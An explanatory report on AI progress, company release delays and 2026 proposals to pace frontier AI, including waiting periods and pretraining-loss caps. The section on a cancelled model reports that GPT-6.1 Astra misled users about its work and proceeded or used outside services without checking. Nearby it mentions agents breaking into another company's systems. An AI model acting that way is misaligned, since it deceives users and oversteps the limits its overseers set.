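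The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much new ideas can speed up training when the hardware stays the same. In this public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Training therefore became nearly six times faster each year, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, although some tricks that work on a tiny model won't carry over to a large one. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work and cost $2,500, mostly because people spent so much time on ideas that failed.

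### Would compute still matter if AI did the research?

If AI takes over the research, ideas should become much easier to produce, and the computers needed to test them may become the main limit on progress. In the example of the 100-day improvement, running the experiments would still take 45 days even if AI did everything else instantly. Progress would then be only 2.2 times as fast as before anyone used AI.

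Better researchers might need fewer experiments. They could choose more promising ones, stop failing ones early and learn more from each result. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes a sixth of the compute to train, the same chips can train six such models instead of one. But researchers at the frontier tend to use the freed compute to test bigger models.

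How much extra research effort helps depends on whether it can substitute for compute. A simple way to express this is

*new ideas = Lᵃ × E^(1−a)*

*L* is research labour, human or AI, *E* is the compute available for experiments, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is a half and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same, ideas arrive ten times as fast. If every idea needed a fixed amount of both labour and compute, the extra labour would make no difference. AI labour also needs chips, so it competes with experiments for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000.

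OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that researchers see agents as a partial replacement for both. The agents still succeeded in only 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run, compared with 79% of those that involved monitoring one.

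*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats compute as much more important than Ho and colleagues' split suggests. In its model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so capability improves at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth slowed from 4.4-fold to 2.1-fold a year, half the rate in logarithms, capability would improve half as fast in this model. If algorithmic progress instead continued regardless of compute, Ho and colleagues' figures imply that capability would improve only about a quarter more slowly.

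It is hard to tell from the historical record whether compute or ideas set the pace, because compute and methods improved together throughout. Whitfill and colleagues' model can't show that AI needs more compute to keep speeding up its own development, because the model assumes this.

Pachocki thinks a run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and AI's results in mathematics are a reason to take that seriously. He notes in OpenAI's post that the mathematical results came one after another once the models were good enough, and that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. But he acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can check a proof by reasoning, but someone usually has to train a model to find out whether a new method works.

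Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the closest available test. Its progress accelerated although its training compute grew no faster than before. If AI assistance caused the acceleration, a shortage of compute had not cancelled out the benefit of extra research effort. METR also found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithmic progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it saw more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

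## Do AI companies hold back finished models, and for how long?

AI companies sometimes hold back working models, and in the best-documented cases the wait has mostly been between three months and a year. Some of these models still lacked the safeguards their makers wanted, so not everyone would call them finished. Anthropic's research sped up in 2026 while its staff were using models that customers could not yet buy.

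The table counts from the earliest known date that some version worked inside the company. The company usually sold a later version.

| Model | Working internally | General release | Main reason the company gave | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | By February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | Misuse, such as fake news | Two students released a copy in August 2019 |
| Meena and LaMDA (Google) | By January 2020 | March 21, 2023, as Bard | Safety and reputation | OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 |
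| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | March 14, 2023 | Fear of starting a race | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | Safety testing and further development | Anthropic released Claude on the same day |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Misuse for hacking | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | Cancelled; planned for October 2026 | It misled users and overstepped its instructions | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |
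| New Anthropic models | By November 2026 | Paused, with no published end date | Misuse filters not yet good enough | OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits |

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in February 2019 but published only a small version. It said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news or impersonate others, so it released larger versions in stages over nine months. In August, two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of rented computing. The public therefore waited about six months for a model of that kind. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, so fear of misuse is the most plausible motive, though critics suspected it of seeking publicity.

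Google waited much longer to release a chatbot. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but executives thought neither met the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the main developers left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company. After ChatGPT became popular, Google's leaders told staff that the company had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot made things up.

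Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. As with the carmakers that suddenly met California's 1966 deadline, this suggests that much of the earlier wait was a choice. Google had a reason to wait because more than half of its revenue came from search advertising, and a chatbot that answers directly leaves less room for adverts. Cost was another obstacle. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, said in early 2023 that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

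The concern about reputation was also reasonable. When Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The public record supports this motive more directly than a wish to protect search revenue, although search was so profitable partly because people trusted Google.

Anthropic gave a more unusual reason for holding back its first Claude. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports an interview in which Dario Amodei said the company had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought the decision had probably given the world a few more months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. His account is retrospective and could be self-flattering, but Anthropic gave a similar one in March 2023. It said it had trained the first version in spring 2022,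 had chosen to use it for safety research, and was releasing Claude now that it was less far ahead of what the public already had.

GPT-4 is a more ordinary case of a company testing its product. OpenAI said it finished training the model in August 2022, and it brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour before the release in March 2023. Some people could use the model sooner, because Microsoft put a version of it into its Bing search engine in February.

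### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic first used the model internally on February 24, 2026, according to its system card (a published account of the model's tests), quoted in *joanv's shortform*. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 but offered it only to selected organisations, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. These organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

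Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* describes the first outside group with access to Mythos as several large companies and more than 40 other organisations. LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that by early June they had found over 10,000 critical flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations. The general release followed on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic's staff had therefore had some version of Mythos for 15 weeks before the public did, and selected outsiders had it for the last nine of those weeks.

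Anthropic's behaviour fits a fear of misuse quite well. It gave Mythos to defenders first, offered them $100 million in free use, and released the model widely once it had stronger safeguards. A shortage of computers may have contributed to the delay, but a company can also deal with a shortage by charging more. Anthropic had already set a high price of $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

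The hold may have protected people less than Anthropic hoped. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Tech Trenches adds that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Even so, the defenders had several weeks to fix flaws they might otherwise have learned about from an attack.

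In October Amodei listed the hold among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The size of that lead is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes a comparison by Ramez Naam in which Mythos was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models in general ability, although another researcher questioned whether the comparison meant much.

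The cost of waiting is also hard to see in Anthropic's sales. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, and most customers could not use Mythos for the first ten weeks of that quarter. Sales might have grown even faster with wider access to Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

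### A cancelled model and a paused release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could do more complicated jobs alone, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on with a task or used outside services without checking first. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that it seemed more deceptive than GPT-6.

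These safety problems would also annoy customers, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold back. It also had reason to worry about its reputation, because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

Protecting sales of GPT-6 Astra is a much less likely motive. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only that month, and OpenAI had been ready to replace it within weeks. The company hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December. Customers therefore waited at most about two months longer for a better Astra.

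Anthropic's latest release pause has no published end date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were not good enough. The six weeks in the headline refer to a separate delay in pretraining the next model.

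Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. If the pause began after that, it had lasted less than a month by early December. Almost the only evidence about the motive so far is Anthropic's own explanation. Tech Trenches notes that the products Anthropic needed to sell that quarter had arrived on time, so the pause may have cost it little at first.

### Did anyone hold back a model to sell smaller improvements?

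None of these cases shows a company holding back a model so that it could sell a series of smaller improvements first, though two look a little like it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model while it was testing GPT-4, and in early 2023 it began charging for a better service based on the weaker model. Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7, a new version of a less capable model, while most customers were waiting for Mythos.

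The timing makes a deliberate plan unlikely in both cases. ChatGPT was free at first, and subscribers received GPT-4 within about six weeks of the paid version's launch. If Anthropic had wanted to sell Opus 4.7 to people who would otherwise have bought Mythos, announcing Mythos in April would have undermined that plan, because customers then knew a better model existed.

A model also brings in the most money while it is new. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Holding back a good model is therefore expensive, especially when a rival may match it by the end of the year.

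A better-supported commercial reason is a lack of computing capacity, which Sam Altman gave as the reason for not offering anything better than GPT-5. OpenAI did not want the shortage, but it still made a choice, because it could have served fewer people with a better model. A company may make the same choice when its best model is too expensive for most customers. If it then sold only a cheaper imitation, the public would get a smaller improvement even though nobody had intended to hold back progress.

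Companies may withhold models, as well as release them, to improve their reputations. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that refusing to sell Mythos could benefit a company preparing to sell shares in the long run. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. With so many launches that year, the timing is weak evidence of planning. In AI critic Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, a friend of his pointed out that outsiders can't separate justified alarm from advertising. A company may also sincerely fear a model and still enjoy the attention.

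### How long is the usual lag?

Among the completed cases in the table, the wait was roughly 3.5 months for Mythos, 7 for GPT-4, 9 for GPT-2, 10 to 12 for the first Claude and 38 for Google's chatbots. These cases are a poor guide to ordinary releases because people remember and write about the long waits. The older ones also come from a time when fewer companies could build such models.

Companies now release models often, but that doesn't mean they release each one soon after finishing it. A company that releases a model every month could be releasing each one six months after it was finished. Measuring the delay requires internal dates, which companies rarely publish.

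An essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, whereas there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. The essay's author therefore adds two months to the American lead, for a total of about nine, and presents the two months as a personal estimate.

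Strictly speaking, the two months are not the American release lag. They are the difference between two lags:

*lead inside the laboratories = lead in public releases + American lag − Chinese lag*

If the allowance is right, American companies take about two and a half months to release a model if Chinese developers take two weeks, and three months if Chinese developers take a month.

One to four months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the delay between finishing and releasing the strongest American models in 2026. Mythos is near the top of that range. Government review may now set a minimum of about a month, because a federal order in 2026 asked companies to submit frontier models at least 30 days before release. Routine updates to existing models could be quicker.

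A lag of three and a half months is noticeable but not enormous. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured for the period after April 2024, the best models gain about 0.2 units of capability in that time, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If progress has sped up since then, the same lag now means a larger gap between released and unreleased models.

### Rivals and open-weight models

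A company can keep a capability from the public only until somebody else releases it. The students who copied GPT-2 cut three months off OpenAI's delay, and Anthropic lost its main reason for waiting when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei said in the interview that once another company had started the race, Anthropic could release its own model.

A company's nearest rivals set the tightest limit on how long it can hold back a finished model. In June 2026 Anthropic expected competitors to have models similar to Mythos within six to twelve months, but GPT-5.5 had already caught up on some hacking tests. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was four months after the general release of Mythos and more than seven months after Anthropic's staff first used it.

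Open-weight models weaken the case for holding a model back, particularly when the motive is fear of misuse. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model and remove its safeguards, a company gains little safety by restricting its own. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate from Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Open models also push prices down, so a company that waits too long may no longer be able to charge much for its model.

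But those four months are partly a result of earlier releases. Developers who are behind can train their models on a better model's answers, which is known as *distillation*, but only if they have access to that model. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's advantage in computing power alone should put it about 13 months ahead of China, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

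If so, withholding a model slows some of the rivals trying to catch up with it. ChinaTalk's author reasons that if American companies held every model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap between them might hardly change. This depends on distillation continuing to work. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. The better a company can prevent distillation after release, the less protection it gains by delaying the release.

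Withholding a finished model does much less to slow a rival such as OpenAI, which has its own computers and research. An American company that waits probably loses more than it gains unless the other American companies wait too.

### Using a model before selling it

A company that delays releasing a model can still use it internally, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so the delay need not slow progress inside the lab. If staff used a new model for 15 weeks before release and it made their research 10% faster, they would gain about ten days of progress.

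Anthropic interviewed the people who developed Mythos and credited the model's improvements to human research, without significant help from earlier models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that the interviews covered only past work, and that any benefit from using Mythos itself would show up only some months later. By autumn, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to the company's own index, up from less than 1% in February. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration during the same period.

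Staff also used other models over those months, so nobody can say how much of the acceleration Mythos caused. But internal use is central to Anthropic's plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz writes that using AI to build better AI is the core of the business, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Waiting hinders a company's research, because the company loses revenue that could pay for computers and learns less about how its model fails in ordinary use. A delay can also apply to the company's own staff. In the essay Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Because that kind of delay gives up some of the research benefit as well as sales, it is better evidence of genuine concern than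 a delay that affects only customers. Anthropic has also announced a short waiting period before it uses new models for capability research.

### Can outsiders check the dates?

Tech Trenches' objection to Anthropic's pretraining dates also applies to releases, because companies supply nearly all the dates on which their models first worked. A company could exaggerate a delay to look responsible, or hide one to avoid customer complaints.

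Outsiders can often confirm a minimum length for a delay. Dozens of organisations were using Mythos from April 2026, so outsiders can confirm the last nine weeks of its 15-week wait without relying on Anthropic's word. The first six weeks are harder to confirm, but Anthropic published the February date in April, well before Amodei began citing the delay as a sacrifice. Google published a paper about Meena three years before Bard, and the conversations in it showed roughly what the chatbot could do. Outsiders know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public never received.

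A share prospectus is more trustworthy than a blog post or an interview because it carries legal risk. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, may also ask a company to provide evidence for its claims. Anthropic submitted its prospectus confidentially on June 1 and amended it five times before publishing it on October 26.

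The protection covers only what the prospectus contains. The prospectus disclosed a delay to pretraining, which lasted more than a month according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), but that doesn't verify the reasons for holding back Mythos. Companies also have a reason to list every possible danger in a prospectus, since investors are more likely to sue over a risk they weren't told about than over one that never happened. Anthropic's prospectus had about 94 pages of risks. Its warning that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors is therefore better evidence that this might happen than that it already had.

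## How much would a deliberate slowdown delay advanced AI?

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI models, rather than delaying their release. When a company only delays a release, customers wait, but its staff can still use the finished model to build the next one. On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for pacing. The available estimates suggest that the steps Anthropic has already taken would delay advanced AI by days or weeks, and that the law Anthropic wants would delay it by a few months.

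### What the two companies proposed

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Smaller research projects are continuing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

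Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen the period. The law would be meant to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

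The wait is one of five principles Amodei wants in legislation. Companies would also have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block training as well as release. More capable models would have to meet higher safety standards.

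In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, instead of a delay. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure capability by perplexity, alongside other tests.

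Pachocki had suggested such limits eight days earlier. He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's pretraining loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR measured for 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, so a limit meant to precede those abilities would have to take effect soon.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies who decides as the main difference between OpenAI's approach and Amodei's. OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

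### Why six weeks might cost two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used it to estimate that Anthropic's planned six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

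The figure is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, six weeks of progress would cut it by about 19%. A training run that would have taken 90 days would then take about 73, so Anthropic would recover 17 of the 42 days it had lost. This is only a rough illustration, since some of the sixfold gain comes from later stages of training. But Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning while it waits.

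StanislavKrym's post quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when anyone develops dangerous AI.

### Why a repeated wait costs more

A waiting period applies to one AI model after another, so its effects build up. Lifland estimated the delay to two milestones: AI that can do all of AI research as well as the best human researchers, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model as Lifland in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

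| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and a model two months older makes it 1.7 times as fast. If a two-month wait left researchers using the older model, work that would take a year with the newest one would take just over 14 months. Slower research also delays the next model. As AI takes over more of the research, using a slightly older model probably slows progress more, which would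 explain why the later milestones slip further.

The figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps would add up until the rule applied. The waiting period would start when the company gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would make the start date hard to fake.

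Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he describes the uncertainty as high. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model, so they are not independent support. The results also depend on how much AI is speeding up research. If AI is helping less than the model assumes, working with an older version for two months would make little difference, and the delays would be shorter.

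In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals wouldn't provide that much time. In their results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 times the length of the wait, and a 60-day wait by 2.1 times. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of almost six months. The AI Futures Project has discussed a rule that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

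### Capping pretraining loss

A cap on pretraining loss would still let companies make large improvements to their models after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, so a cap set in 2023 at roughly GPT-4's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to later training and the shift to reasoning models.

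Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov tested how well the pretrained version of each predicted text written after its training data ended, then fitted this equation:

*capability = a + b × loss + c × release date*

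Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *c*, the rate at which scores rise among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so models with equal loss improved 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%).

If the same were true of the leading companies, a year-long cap would allow about six months of ordinary progress, and so delay capabilities by about six months (three to eight months using the ends of the interval). This is a much longer delay than a 14-day wait would cause, but it would depend on every leading company keeping to the cap.

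Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. Under a cap, they would have to rely entirely on other ways of improving their models, and might get better at them. Ivanov therefore treats a halving of progress as the most a cap could achieve. The sample may also mislead because some of the improvement at a fixed loss could come from distilling better closed models, whose progress a cap would slow.

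The choice of test text doesn't seem to matter much. OpenAI measured loss on programs, but Ivanov found almost the same result with web pages and other writing.

Companies may have little pretraining compute left to redirect. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for later training rose from about 5% to 55%. If this is right, moving all the remaining pretraining compute to later training would increase compute for later training by only about an eighth. Moving researchers might have a larger effect.

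Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise a more basic problem with capping pre-training perplexity. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could probably build still more capable models without exceeding the cap.

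Companies could also inflate their models' losses to make the models look less capable than they are. A model that never used the letter Z would give no probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite even if it was extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones. Even without tricks, scores are hard to compare, because companies use different test texts and split text into pieces differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, and Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty himself.

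A cap would also let unused discoveries build up, which Larsen and colleagues call an *overhang*. Researchers would keep finding better ways to pretrain models, and capabilities could rise quickly if the cap ended or one company broke it. Spies might steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, because almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang and the time gained may be worth it. They would prefer a cap that also limited research into pretraining methods.

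### What American rivals would do

One company's slowdown delays advanced AI much less if a rival would have reached it at about the same time. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critic contrasts Amodei's appeal with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The releases show that Google had no general pause on releases that autumn, but they don't show how it would respond to a slowdown by Anthropic, since it must have started work on the models earlier.

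OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This resembles the case of two companies that would both earn more by waiting but would each launch anyway. Each laboratory might accept a slowdown if it could see that the others were keeping to it.

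Embedded evaluators could help, because they could report on work that rivals can't see. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. But according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

An agreement among competitors to slow development may also break competition law, as the European carmakers' agreement on diesel exhausts did. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid this problem, but only in the country that passed it.

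### Would China catch up?

Amodei wrote in September that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. He thinks that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. To gain that time without falling behind, the United States would have to widen its lead, or Chinese developers would have to slow down too.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, even without an agreement, because some of their progress comes from following them. They can distill American models, copy methods already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy training data and practice tasks for much less. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months in public releases. The ChinaTalk essay estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow.

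The larger figure comes mainly from a comparison of compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its estimate of a 13-month American lead rests on that ratio and on how capability has risen with compute in the past. Ho and colleagues' central figures give a somewhat smaller lead:

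*0.168 × ln(16) ≈ 0.47 units of capability*

At their average rate of 0.55 units a year, that is about ten months. This counts only the direct effect of larger training runs, not any benefit from running more experiments.

Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, America could give up a lot of compute and keep most of its lead. Its sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, so if American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose about a quarter of the 13-month lead that compute gives them, or a little over three months. A ChinaTalk article concludes that limits on compute would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

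There is little evidence for the gain from following a leader. The Institute for Progress had only a few experiments, including some with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One objection is that Chinese developers may get more out of each chip, which would make the comparison of compute misleading. ChinaTalk's writer is not convinced, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and American companies can copy Chinese efficiency methods.

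American companies have also been making their models harder to copy. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. But customers can still see what a coding agent does on their own computers, so other developers can train on its actions and check the resulting code by running it. If the defences work, Chinese models should fall further behind. They would also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would delay them less.

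Learning from a leader also helps less as the follower catches up. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models and, at the usual pace, might match the best public ones in about seven months. After that they would have to advance with far fewer chips and nobody to follow, so they would probably slow down. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further.

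Better estimates of the gap may not settle the policy debate. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety about China rests partly on advantages that matter little here. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the supply of advanced chips and memory is what limits its computing power.

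### Objections to the plans

Some critics want a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing to China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

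Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can do this safely, and would like him to say whether he would support a pause that every country joined. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. A four-month delay is useful if the work needs another year or two, but achieves very little if it needs many years.

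Other critics oppose even the milder rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to keep out newcomers. Amodei would apply his principles only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups. But a newcomer that began to catch up would face the same requirements, perhaps with much less money to meet them.

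HotAir's opinion column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Amodei of seeking rules that would serve Anthropic, arguing that the outside auditors would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to the company and its allies. The alleged ties are a good reason to choose auditors who are independent of the companies they inspect. They are weaker evidence about Amodei's motives, because a compulsory wait would also slow Anthropic, which relies heavily on its own models for research.

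Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic told investors the pretraining delay was a business risk before its shares went on sale, then presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors were rewarding the delay.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later training anyway. In that case, the announced delay would have changed almost nothing. Another commenter points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Those moves are harder to explain as part of an ordinary training schedule and could slow the company for longer than six weeks.

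## How should forecasts of advanced AI allow for company decisions?

Estimating when advanced AI will arrive after a delay requires a forecast of when it would arrive without one. Most forecasts already assume something about what companies will spend and release, though forecasters don't always say what. Assumptions about the speed of research matter most because they can move the date by years, whereas a release lag usually moves it by a few months.

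### Trends, models and surveys

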